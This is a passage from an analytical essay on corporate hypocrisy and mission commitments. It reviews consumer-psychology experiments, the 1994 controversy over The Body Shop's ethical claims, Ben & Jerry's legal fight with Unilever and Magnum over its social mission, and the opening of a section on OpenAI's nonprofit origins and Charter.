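If the company is then caught polluting, it has failed to meet a standard it set for itself, and people need to explain why. One explanation is that it never meant what it said and only wanted the credit. The statement that earned their trust now counts against the company, and Wagner's participants saw more hypocrisy in this situation.

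A company that makes its statement only after it has been caught gains much less from it, because people are already suspicious. But it also gives them less reason to feel deceived. They can read a late statement as a promise to do better, which the conduct they already know about does not break. That may be why the late claim scored lower for hypocrisy. The company would presumably lose this excuse if it polluted again, although neither experiment tested that.

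A company that commits to responsibility early gains trust until its conduct contradicts the commitment. Whether the commitment leaves the company better or worse off depends on how likely the contradiction is and how many people notice it. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to follow the same participants from the announcement to the contradiction and compare the trust gained with the trust lost.

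### What a good record is worth

Vanhamme and Grobben (2009) studied companies that responded to bad publicity by pointing to their good works. This defence worked better for companies with a long history of such works than for those with a short one. The researchers attributed the difference to people being less sceptical of companies that had been doing good for years.

Chen and colleagues varied the strength of a company's record of good works in experiments with the American and British public. They invented a retailer that worked to reduce youth unemployment in rural areas. In the strong version, it had given £2 million every year for a decade, whether or not it made a profit, and ranked among the top three retailers for this work. In the weak version, its gifts were less than a third of the industry average and it skipped them in bad years. A control group read nothing about good works.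 Participants in the second study then learned that the retailer had opened a shop on a wetland and that the local bird population had fallen by 55%.

The third study used other combinations of good works and harm, and the fourth used environmental scorecards instead of stories. The average hypocrisy ratings were as follows.

| Study | Participants | Scale | Strong record | Weak record | No record |
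|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 190 in Britain | 7 points | 3.76 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Third | 325 in Britain | 7 points | 3.75 | 4.42 | 4.50 |
| Fourth | 576 in the United States | 11 points | 5.57 | 7.49 | 7.65 |

A strong record made the retailer look less hypocritical in all three studies. A weak record did not, and in the second study people rated the company with a weak record as more hypocritical, on average, than the company with no record.

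A good record might protect a company in two ways. People may treat good deeds as credits, which offset a misdeed as long as they outweigh it. Or they may treat them as credentials, which change how they interpret the misdeed, so that they see the loss of the birds as an accident rather than proof of indifference. Chen and colleagues found that a strong record made the retailer seem warmer. People who saw it as warmer also tended to see its motives as genuine, and those who saw its motives as genuine tended to rate it as less hypocritical. This seems to fit the credentials explanation better, though the experiments weren't designed to separate the two.

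These results look like the opposite of Wagner's, as Chen and colleagues note. They think earlier researchers failed to distinguish companies that act in bad faith from companies that fall short because they lack the means.

A simpler explanation may be that Wagner's company had made a statement, while Chen's retailer had given £2 million a year for ten years. People readily conclude that a company didn't mean what it said, but they find it harder to dismiss a decade of large gifts. If so, a founding mission gives a company little protection unless the company also builds a substantial record of acting on it.

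This protection does not appear in every study. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Shim and Yang in which a company's history of good works had no effect on perceived hypocrisy.

### Good and bad acts in the same field

People might be less forgiving when a company misbehaves in the same field where it claims to do good. A retailer that protects birds and then destroys a wetland contradicts itself more directly than one that helps unemployed teenagers and then does the same. This question matters for AI companies founded on safety because critics usually accuse them of safety failures.

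In their fourth study, Chen and colleagues gave the retailer an environmental record and had it harm either the environment or the local community. A better record lowered perceived hypocrisy in both cases. The standardised effect (where 0 means no relationship) was −0.39 when the harm was to the community and −0.30, about three-quarters as large, when it was to the environment. The difference between the two effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study found a clearer difference, but the group averages in the manuscript are inconsistent with the overall averages, so the fourth study is safer to rely on.

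A 2011 study by Janney and Gove, which Chen and colleagues cite, offers some support from outside the laboratory. Janney and Gove examined companies caught up in a scandal over backdated stock options and found that investors tended to punish companies more harshly when the misconduct was in the same field as their good works.

### Poor results and ulterior motives

*Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* (2024) reports six studies in which a company's account of its good works conflicted with the news. Participants saw hypocrisy both when the news revealed an ulterior motive and when it showed only that the company had failed to do what it had said it would. Such failures seem more forgivable than ulterior motives, since a company can try honestly and fail.

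Participants also acted on the hypocrisy they perceived, or said they intended to. They wrote social media posts accusing the companies of hypocrisy, and perceived hypocrisy was associated with moral outrage, boycotts, selling shares and less interest in working for the company.

Wagner, Korschun and Troebs similarly conclude in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy* that people can come to see a company as hypocritical because it was deceptive or merely because it was inconsistent. Public anger at a company's hypocrisy is therefore poor evidence that the company lied. An AI laboratory that drifted from its mission, or knowingly compromised on it for what it thought were good reasons, could face the same accusation as one that never believed in it.

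The *Hypocrites!* studies also found that the more credible companies suffered more from conflicting information. This seems to conflict with the case of Chen's retailer, whose record protected it. One possible explanation is that the news in the *Hypocrites!* studies cast doubt on the good works themselves, whereas nobody disputed that the retailer had given the money, even when it opened its shop on the wetland. A good reputation may help a company survive a lapse that doesn't cast doubt on its past achievements, but make matters worse when those achievements turn out to be less than it claimed. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

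### From invented companies to real ones

Groza's and Yoon's participants were all undergraduates. Chen and colleagues did better by recruiting from the general public, but between 28% and 45% of the recruits in each study failed simple checks on whether they had read the material. The remaining participants were probably more attentive than the average newspaper reader.

Participants have no prior opinion of an invented company to bias their answers, but they also know only one good thing and one bad thing about it. People who use an AI company's products every day have other reasons to like or distrust it, and these may matter more than its founding mission.

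Participants in the experiments also read the claim and the contradiction in one sitting, while BP took three years to begin retreating from its 2020 pledge and five to abandon most of it. Many people will have forgotten a promise, or never heard of it, by the time a company breaks it. The penalty for an early claim may therefore be smaller in real life, unless journalists or campaigners remind the public of what the company said.

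Most of the companies sold consumer goods or ran shops, and none developed AI. Participants in Chen's experiments rated the harms as moderate. People might judge a company differently if it had said that its technology might endanger humanity and then built it anyway. They might be much less forgiving, or they might find the danger too remote to care about.

Finally, the researchers decided what the company had done wrong and told the participants. A real company can dispute the facts, or accept them and deny that they contradict its promises. Experts disagree about what a responsible company should do about AI safety, and much of the public argument takes place before anyone has established that a company contradicted its promises.

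## The Body Shop and the 1994 investigation of its ethical claims

In September 1994 the American journalist Jon Entine accused The Body Shop of falling far short of the principles it promoted. The company disputed some of his factual claims and called others irrelevant.

Anita Roddick opened the first Body Shop in Brighton, England, in 1976 and ran the business with her husband, Gordon. By 1994 it had 1,128 shops, according to the New York Times report *Body Shop's Green Image Is Attacked* (Stevenson, 1994). The company campaigned for human rights and against testing cosmetics on animals, and it bought some ingredients from poor communities under the slogan "Trade Not Aid". It also spent $450,000 to start The Big Issue, a newspaper that homeless people sell on British streets.

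These principles brought The Body Shop much of the publicity that other cosmetics firms get from advertising. *Message in her bottles* (Barwick, 1994) cites Roddick's estimate, from her 1991 autobiography, that press coverage gave the company about £2 million of free publicity a year. The company's first mission statement, from 1980, promised "the most honest cosmetics company in the world", according to McSpotlight's *What's Wrong with the Body Shop?*, a reference list by hostile campaigners. Paul Holmes, who covered the affair for the public relations trade, recalled that Roddick had condemned most of her competitors as frauds who "exploit women" for profit.

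### What Entine alleged

Entine's article, "Shattered Image", appeared in *Business Ethics*, a small Minneapolis magazine, on 1 September 1994 and quoted 22 sources. In a later dossier, *A Social and Environmental Audit of The Body Shop*, Entine (1996) puts the total at more than 150 sources, over 50 of them on tape, including former finance chiefs and quality control managers. The dossier is partisan, and he first prepared it because the company's lawyers were threatening him.

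In *Body Shop Scrutinized*, Bavaria, Becker and Billenness (1994) give a better guide to which charges held up. They worked for Franklin Research and Development, a Boston firm that invested for clients who cared about companies' social records, and published their review two weeks after Entine's article. They warned that they were not chemists, lawyers or anthropologists, and did not try to reach a definitive verdict.

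In 1970 Jane Saunders and Peggy Short opened The Body Shop in Berkeley, California, selling natural-sounding cosmetics in plain plastic bottles. Entine says that Roddick visited the shop that year and later copied its name, its look and much of its catalogue. The Berkeley catalogue offered "bottles 20¢ or bring your own", and Roddick's offered "bottles 12p or bring your own".

Dixon (1994) reported in *Besieged Body Shop comes out fighting* that the company replied that Saunders and Short had testified they never accused Roddick of stealing the name. But the company had paid them $3.5 million for the American, Japanese and Israeli rights to that name, and Entine says the deal bound them to silence, so their failure to complain proves little. If Entine transcribed the catalogues correctly, it is hard to believe that Roddick had never seen the Berkeley one.

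The Body Shop refused any ingredient that a supplier had tested on animals for the cosmetics industry within the past five years, so a test from 1989 no longer counted in 1994. Entine called the policy a sham. Animal People's *Body Shop animal testing policy alleged "a sham"* (1994) set out his evidence, including an internal memo from May 1992 in which the company acknowledged that 46.5% of its ingredients had been tested on animals, up from 34% a year earlier. The company had also bought vitamin E acetate for sunscreen from a supplier that tested it on animals in 1989 and 1991. The Body Shop classed the ingredient as a pharmaceutical, which exempted it from the rule.

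The company could point to the libel case it won in July 1993 against Channel 4, a British broadcaster, over a documentary that accused it of misleading customers about animal testing. Its catalogue also admitted that no cosmetics company could promise ingredients with no history of animal tests. But in 1989 a German court had barred it from advertising that it tested neither its raw materials nor its products on animals. The tests themselves are well documented, but whether the slogan "Against Animal Testing" misled shoppers remained in dispute.

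The Body Shop at first called its products "natural" and later "naturally-based". In 1992 Roddick told Business Ethics, which later published Entine's article, that the company used "food stuffs rather than chemical formulas". Bavaria and colleagues had trouble finding any Body Shop product without synthetic ingredients. A company manager told them that the main ingredient in many products was water, which is natural, but they pointed out that almost any shampoo would count as natural by that standard.

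In its formal reply, the company said that it had never promised wholly natural products and did not hide the synthetic ingredients. It also argued, according to *Body Shop ter discussie* in the Belgian newspaper De Tijd, that a conditioner can contain only about 1.5% Amazonian nut oil because any more leaves the hair greasy. That explains the small amount of oil, but not why the company promoted the nuts so heavily.

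Entine wrote that only a tiny fraction of the company's purchases came through Trade Not Aid, its scheme for trading with poor communities. Richard Adams of New Consumer, a British research group, had been asking for the exact share since the previous autumn without receiving it. The company did disclose that it bought £1.2 million of goods through the scheme in the 1994 financial year, double the year before. From this Adams calculated that the producers had received 0.165% of what shoppers spent in the 1993 financial year. Gordon Roddick called this a "percentage game", because the projects took up far more of the company's time and money than their share of purchases suggested.

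Bavaria and colleagues examined one project, in which the Kayapo people of Brazil produced nut oil for a conditioner. The anthropologist Terence Turner told them that the Kayapo still earned most of their income by selling logging and mining concessions, and he called the project "a public relations ploy above all". Darrell Posey, an anthropologist who had worked with both the Kayapo and the company, thought it had done as well as anyone could expect against the loggers. Everyone agreed that the Kayapo wanted it to stay. Although the reviewers did not fault the company for trying, they objected to its leaflets, which they considered accurate in detail but likely to persuade customers that most of its ingredients came from such projects.

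Franchisees owned and ran most Body Shops, and bought their stock from the company. Some said the company had misled them about what they would earn. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an investigation in March 1994, which the company dismissed as a routine response to one complaint. Between 1989 and 1992, however, the FTC received more than 1,360 complaints about franchises and similar ventures and opened only 78 investigations. The head of the American Franchisee Association had received complaints from about 10 of the company's 58 franchisees, and said the company treated them no better than most franchisors did.

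Two lesser charges were weaker. The company had spilled shampoo and shower gel from its New Jersey warehouse, but Bavaria and colleagues considered the known total of about 62 gallons immaterial compared with its "impressive" record of environmental auditing. Its charitable giving had been low, at 0.89% of pre-tax profit, but rose to nearly 3% in the 1994 financial year, above the American corporate average of 1.9%.

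### The company's reply

The Body Shop issued a 32-page "Memorandum of Response to the Allegations of Jon Entine" several days before the article came out, apparently without having seen it. The company answered the main allegations in turn and described the projects it had paid for. It sent the memorandum to the magazine's subscribers and also circulated a six-page dossier on Entine. It hired Hill & Knowlton, the public relations firm that had worked for cigarette makers in the 1950s, to help with the crisis.

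Much of the reply concerned Entine's methods. The company accused him of a "single-minded campaign of vilification" and of misleading American regulators about whom he worked for. According to The Independent's *Body Shop goes on the offensive against Entine*, it also said that he had leaked his findings to lower the share price and so attract higher bids for the article. His agent was asking £7,000 for the British rights. Entine answered that he had documents and tape recordings, and that the company was attacking him to deflect criticism.

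The company's most useful point was its breakdown of his 22 sources. It described ten as disgruntled former employees or franchisees, competitors, or people who had failed to win its business. Four others had denied their quotations or said he had used them out of context, and five had only given opinions on social investment. Readers had good reason to be wary of the ten, but people who have fallen out with a company are often the only ones who both know how it works and will talk about it. Several of the charges also rested on documents.

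Several prominent people defended the company. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader said Entine wanted smaller and better companies to be perfect and should go after General Electric and Monsanto instead. Ben Cohen, co-founder of Ben & Jerry's, resigned from the magazine's advisory board in protest at what he called a "diatribe". Robert Triefus, who had run the company's American public relations, offered a more convincing defence. He told Holmes that Roddick liked to talk about what the company hoped to do, and people inferred that it was doing more than it really was. He did not believe anyone had set out to mislead.

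Bavaria and colleagues also declined to say whether the company had misled people on purpose. But they still held it responsible for the impression it left, because it had benefited from that impression and Roddick had denounced other firms for exaggerating. The company's treatment of its critics troubled them most. It had refused to give Adams the figures he had asked for, partly because he was close to Entine.

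### Why a small magazine published it

Critics had complained about the company for years, but little of their criticism had been published. According to Entine, the British magazine International Management toned down an article on the Berkeley shop in 1986 after Gordon Roddick threatened its editor, and the Mail on Sunday dropped a similar story in 1991 after letters from the company's lawyers. English libel law favoured the company because it required publishers to prove that what they printed was true.

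The Channel 4 verdict showed how expensive a loss could be. The jury awarded £273,000 for lost profit and £1,000 each to the company and the two Roddicks, according to *Body Shop wins damages over TV smear* (Macdonald, 1993). The total matches the £276,000 given in the catalogue entry for a radio interview with Roddick from the time, though some later reports give lower totals. Costs added about £1.5 million. The court also barred Channel 4 from suggesting that the company's stance on the environment and human rights was "insincere and a mere device to make money", according to *Edinburgh Television Festival* (Williams, 1994). When the new controversy broke in August 1994, the channel's lawyers reportedly advised that it could not broadcast even news reports about it.

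Entine first prepared the story for the American network ABC, which did not broadcast it, and then for Vanity Fair, which turned it down. *Body Shop 'blocked story on green policy'* (Ward, 1994) reports that he blamed the threat of a British injunction. People at the magazine told Stevenson that the company's threats had not decided the matter.

Business Ethics was less exposed because it had no British edition. Down To Earth's *Dubious credentials* (1994) reported that the magazine would not distribute the issue in Commonwealth countries either. Its readers were also the people most likely to care, since they ran or invested in companies that made similar promises. Before publication, The Body Shop's lawyers wrote to the magazine threatening a libel action, but the publisher, Marjorie Kelly, went ahead. Some of the company's supporters suspected she wanted the publicity.

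Admiration for The Body Shop had also delayed scrutiny of its claims. Kelly admitted to "very mixed feelings" about exposing a company her readers regarded as a star, and her magazine had questioned Roddick in a friendlier setting two years earlier. Franklin had given the company its highest social rating in 1991 and later conceded that it needed to check companies' claims more diligently. The director of New Consumer told Entine that environmental and development groups, drawn by the company's success, would be partly to blame for not having challenged it earlier.

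But some of these admirers had the strongest reasons to investigate. An ethical investment firm that recommends a company on its social record can lose its reputation if the record is false, and fair trade groups had to worry that customers would become cynical about all such claims. Disappointed franchisees had money at stake. Entine had a story he could sell, and its value depended on the company's good name. Roddick's public statements gave all of them specific claims to check against invoices, ingredient lists and government files, which made the company a much more interesting target than a rival that had never called itself honest or natural.

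### The share price and the ethical investors

The Body Shop's shares fell about 18%, from just under 250 pence before the story broke to 205 pence, the lowest price that Bavaria and colleagues give. Measured from the 264 pence they had reached earlier in 1994, the fall was 22%. Nearly all of the fall from just under 250 pence came from rumours before publication. The shares rose 2.6% the day after the article appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Body Shop's Stock Rebounds* (1994). These prices rule out the claim in one wiki, Gnomon Chronicles' *Shattered Image (nonfiction)*, that the article temporarily halved the company's market value.

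Franklin sold 45,950 shares on 17 and 22 June, two months before the Financial Times reported the sale. It was worried about a fast-growing American competitor and expected a critical article to lower the share price, but it had not yet decided whether the criticism was fair. The newspapers also got these details slightly wrong, reporting a recent sale of 50,000 shares, which some attributed to ethical concerns. The holding was worth little more than £100,000, so the sale mattered to the market mainly because an ethical investor had made it.

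Other ethical investors disagreed about what to do. National Provident, a British fund manager, removed The Body Shop from its approved list. The research group EIRIS continued to support the company and complained that critics were comparing it with perfection rather than with other companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Body Shop Flap Reveals Challenges of Socially Responsible Investing* (1994). The fund founder Amy Domini attributed any problems to "sloppiness and highhandedness" rather than a plan to deceive.

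Customers' views are harder to judge. The company soon announced that its half-year profit had risen from $15.8 million to $19.3 million, but that half-year began in March and ended just as the article came out.

### Social audits, new owners and insolvency

In October 1994 the company announced that it had hired Kirk Hanson, a Stanford business ethicist who was also on the advisory board of Business Ethics, to evaluate its social record. Hanson said that he and the company had been in contact before the crisis but that the article had sped things up. He also said he had complete independence and access to all company records. His 1995 report supported Entine on Trade Not Aid, finding that the gap between the company's performance and what its promotions had implied was wider there than in any other area. That finding comes from extracts in McSpotlight, whose compilers were looking for criticism,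 but the company published Hanson's full assessment alongside its own.

The company's first social audit followed in January 1996. The New Economics Foundation, a think tank, verified it, and the company estimated that about 5,000 people had taken part. *Stake-out at the Body Shop* (Nicholson-Lord, 1996) reported that two-fifths of British franchisees and nearly two-thirds of American ones were dissatisfied with how head office communicated with them. Yet the overwhelming majority considered the company's campaigns honest and effective. Entine was right that many franchisees were unhappy, but the audit does not support his sources' portrayal of franchisees who regarded the company as a fraud. The company later replaced its five-year rule on animal testing with a fixed cut-off date of 31 December 1990, the kind of rule that some animal welfare groups had wanted. It still allowed ingredients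 tested for other purposes.

Roddick stepped down as chief executive in 1998. In 2006 the company was bought by L'Oréal, a leading firm in the industry she had spent years denouncing. Shareholders had written the company's values into its memorandum of association in 1994, but a sole owner can amend it, whereas Ben & Jerry's had relied on a contract with its buyer. L'Oréal sold The Body Shop to the Brazilian cosmetics group Natura in 2017, and the investment firm Aurelius took over at the end of 2023. The British business became insolvent in February 2024, almost thirty years after Entine's article and under the company's third owner since the Roddicks, so the insolvency is very weak evidence of how much the scandal harmed the company.

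## Ben & Jerry's and the contract meant to protect its social mission

Ben & Jerry's had far more legal protection against a buyer than The Body Shop did. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on issues unrelated to ice cream, such as military spending. Food Online (2000) reported that when Unilever bought the company in 2000, the founders said they would have preferred it to stay independent but hoped it would "continue to expand its role in society". Many people believe the law forced the sale. Page and Katz (2012) quote a lawyer who said the board had to sell to the highest bidder, and they call this a standard version of the story.

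### What the 2000 agreement gave each side

The merger agreement, which Cohen later filed in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), set up a board of 11. Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, chose one director, a company called Meadowbrook Lane chose two, and the chief executive had a seat. The other seven, known as Class I directors, came from the old board and chose their own successors. Conopco had to elect whomever they nominated, and could remove one of them only if a majority of the seven asked for it in writing.

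The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably thought the step would damage the brand. Unilever kept finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not assign to the board. It had final approval of the annual business plan, and it could replace the chief executive after consulting in good faith with a committee of two directors, at first Cohen and Greenfield. The company also had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity for ten years, and to continue after that unless the work of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity, stopped being "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever.

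The board's powers had no end date. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

But the agreement also specified who could sue over which promise, in a clause near the end, section 9.07.

| Promise | Who could sue, besides the parties to the agreement |
|---|---|
| Election and removal of independent directors | Directors in office just before the breach, and nominees whom Unilever refused to appoint |
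| Board's authority over the social mission and brand | Nobody |
| Consultation about the chief executive | Nobody |
| Annual charitable giving | Nobody |
| Jobs, operations in Vermont, a living wage and a $5 million venture fund | Two named people, Jeffrey Furman and Henry Morgan, acting together at Unilever's expense |

The parties to the contract were Ben & Jerry's, Conopco, and a subsidiary Conopco had set up for the merger. If Unilever overrode the board on the social mission, the only party with a clear right to sue was therefore Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever owned. Food Online had reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. They could do so over jobs and the venture fund but not over the mission, so readers of the announcement would have thought the mission much safer than it was.

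### The Israel decision and the 2022 settlement

For about twenty years this hardly mattered. The columnist Beth Kowitt called the period "a happy union" in *Ben & Jerry's vs Unilever is the end of corporate do-gooderism*, and Ben & Jerry's grew into a €1 billion brand. The independent directors say they used their authority to prevent the closure of a Vermont factory and to resist cheaper ingredients. Their account comes from an advocate's brief published by the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), and Unilever and Magnum dispute much of it.

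In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The directors say Unilever supported the decision at first. But Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, sued over the end of a 34-year business relationship, and some investors sued Unilever, alleging that it had misled them about the decision. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to Zinger so sales could continue.

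Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue, with the two directors Unilever had appointed voting against. Unilever said it had the right to make the deal. Each side could find support in the agreement. It let the board stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark, but it left operations to Unilever, and Unilever, rather than the chief executive, had made this deal.

Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled in December 2022. Ice cream stayed on sale across Israel and the West Bank, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*, so the board lost on the question it had sued over. In return, Unilever made a second written promise, acknowledging the board's primary responsibility for the mission, and agreed to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. A later amendment added $2 million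 a year, for at least ten years, for Canaan Fair Trade, which works with Palestinian farmers.

### The 2024 lawsuit and the chief executive

The directors sued again in November 2024, saying that Unilever had blocked four statements about Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they went ahead. The first statement, in December 2023, called for "peace and a permanent and immediate ceasefire". The directors also said that Unilever had refused to fund recipients Mittal chose under the settlement, including Human Rights Watch. They later added a complaint that Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice-cream business, had stopped a post for President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 because it named Trump. The post covered the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and climate change.

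Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's. Nelson Peltz, an investor on Unilever's board, had told the Financial Times that "Ben & Jerry's job is to sell ice cream, not to make political statements".

The agreement is less clear about political statements than either side suggests. It let the board veto marketing but did not expressly let the board publish over the owner's objection. The articles of incorporation attached to it describe the social mission as "progressive" and "nonpartisan", and an owner could cite "nonpartisan" against a post about Trump. The articles also commit the company to seeking "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice", which fits a call for a ceasefire well. The directors have a stronger argument from the 2022 settlement, which they say reaffirmed their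 authority over public statements about the mission.

On 3 March 2025 Unilever told the board that it intended to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, who had started at Ben & Jerry's as a tour guide more than thirty years earlier. The directors say that his annual review criticised him for giving in to the board, and that ter Kulve had told him a year earlier to "fix" it, adding, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily. Unilever had the right to replace him, provided it consulted the directors properly. The directors say Unilever gave them four days to respond and announced its decision before the consulting committee existed.

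### Magnum and the nine-year limit

Greenfield resigned in September 2025, after 47 years, saying the company had lost its freedom to speak on social issues (Chapman, 2025, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed 'independence'*). On 6 December Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping just under 20% of the shares. The directors say Magnum had assured investors that the spin-off would not change Ben & Jerry's unusual governance.

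Little more than a week later, Magnum limited independent directors to nine years, counting past service. This disqualified Mittal, who had joined in 2008, and two colleagues, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson. Magnum also asked the remaining directors to commit to a code of conduct, which the directors say would have given the company control over their personal phones and social media. By 23 January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

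Magnum had a case for these changes. Long-serving directors can become unaccountable, especially if they choose their own successors, and nine years is a familiar limit in British corporate governance. The 2000 agreement already required directors to follow Unilever's code of business conduct. In court, the owners argued that they had amended the bylaws lawfully, that the amendments only put existing requirements in writing, and that the directors had waived their right to object. In Barchart's *Ben & Jerry's enhances governance of board to ensure longevity of social mission*, the company presented the changes as a way to protect the mission.

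Even so, the directors seem to have the better reading of the agreement on this point. It requires the owner to elect the people the independent directors nominate. The only people it makes ineligible are members of the old board who obstructed or disparaged the sale in 2000, and it sets no limit on length of service. Magnum can say that refusing to re-elect directors is different from removing them, since they serve one-year terms, but the requirement to elect nominees seems to apply either way.

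### Judge Castel's ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, including the claims about censorship. He ruled that the agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, and he did not decide who was right about most of the dispute.

Castel acknowledged that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting the directors' power to sue, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The directors had argued that such a reading would make their rights illusory, because those rights would depend on Unilever policing itself. They described the result fairly, but section 9.07 appears to provide for it.

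Two claims survived in full, both about money due under the 2022 settlement. The directors say Unilever failed to pay $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million a year for Palestinian almonds. Castel allowed them to pursue these payments on their own behalf, and Unilever and Magnum agreed that the claims could proceed for now. The directors can also challenge the new eligibility rules, probably because section 9.07 lets individual directors enforce the ban on removing them. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

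Magnum stressed that Castel had ruled only on whether the surviving claims had a legal basis, not on their merits (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*). Castel also dismissed the other claims without finding that Unilever had respected the board's authority.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors: a civil rights lawyer, the head of PolicyLink, and the head of an environmental group. Their backgrounds do not suggest loyalty to a multinational. Under the 2000 agreement the independent directors would have chosen them, but the company used an executive search with a recruitment agency, according to ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry’s appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*. The company also announced plans to replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson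 said the appointments followed the merger agreement, according to Wells-Spackman (2026), *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*.

On 4 September Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, accusing her of abusing colleagues, favouring friends for board seats and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyers call the counterclaims intimidation and say Unilever executives once dismissed the allegations as slander. She is suing Unilever separately for defamation. The directors say an audit of the foundation found no wrongdoing, but they also say Unilever has refused to show them the report. If Magnum can prove its allegations, it had a serious reason to want a new chair, but that would not explain why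 it needed rules that affected the whole board.

### Brazil nuts and dairy workers

Ben & Jerry's fell short of its claims long before Unilever owned it. Around 1990 it launched Rainforest Crunch, an ice cream with Brazil nuts, and told customers on the packaging that their money would help forest peoples start a nut-processing cooperative. The cooperative could not meet demand, and most of the nuts came from commercial suppliers. Paul Hawken, an environmental writer whom the company had hired to assess its social record, questioned whether the packaging gave customers an accurate impression. The company published his assessment and dropped the claim.

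Ben & Jerry's already had its independent board when Migrant Justice, an organisation of immigrant farmworkers in Vermont, publicised low pay, long hours and poor housing on the dairy farms that supplied the company. Ben & Jerry's agreed in 2015 to join the organisation's Milk with Dignity programme, but signed a binding contract only in October 2017, after repeated protests. The company pays participating farms extra, the farms follow a code that workers helped write, and an independent council checks that they do. Migrant Justice signed the contract itself, so it has the standing in court that the directors lacked when they tried to defend the social mission.

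A consumer group, the Organic Consumers Association, made a different complaint about the dairies in 2018. It sued over advertising that described "happy cows" and "caring dairies", alleging that much of the milk came from large industrial farms. According to Manatt's *Challenge to Ben & Jerry’s ‘Humanely Sourced’ Claims Moves Forward*, a judge refused to dismiss the suit, so the group could pursue its allegations, though it had not proved them.

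### Founders who no longer control the company

In the Rainforest Crunch episode, the people who professed the mission also ran the company, so they could correct the packaging once they accepted that it was misleading. They lost that power when they sold control of the company in 2000, and their sincerity is now poor evidence of how it will behave. There is little reason to doubt that Cohen is sincere. A photograph with Birchall (2026), *They ain’t got no soul*, shows him at a festival in London in 2026 wearing a badge that read "Yo Magnum, Free Ben & Jerry's". Greenfield gave up his position over the dispute.

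The company's new owners accepted its social mission as a condition of the purchase, but later disagreed with the directors about what the mission required. "Mission drift" describes this failure poorly, because the owners made identifiable decisions about Israel, the chief executive and the board. The dispute also does not show that the founders were insincere.

Magnum still describes the brand as a "bold voice for social justice", according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026). If the directors' allegations about blocked statements are true, that description is misleading, and Magnum is responsible for it rather than Cohen or Greenfield. Ben & Jerry's directors had the right to enforce control over their own seats, but not to enforce the mission. A founder who wants the mission of an ice-cream maker or an AI laboratory to survive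 a change of control needs to give someone outside the new owner's control the right to enforce it.

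## OpenAI from nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

Unlike Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI has a mission that people outside the company can enforce. It began as a Delaware nonprofit based in California, so the attorneys general of both states can take it to court for abandoning its purpose. In 2025 they used that power to change how OpenAI restructured. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued over the mission and lost in 2026 because he had waited too long.

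### What the founders promised

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They said it would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers pledged $1 billion, according to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the founders thought a nonprofit was the most trustworthy kind of organisation to build such a technology, and contrasted it with the field's leading laboratory, which Google owned. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of the later restructuring, quotes Altman explaining the choice in 2017: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

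In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that set out in more detail its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

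The Charter's most unusual promise was that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

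Few companies have promised, as OpenAI did, to help a competitor win. But an outsider would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken this promise, because the company itself would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI.

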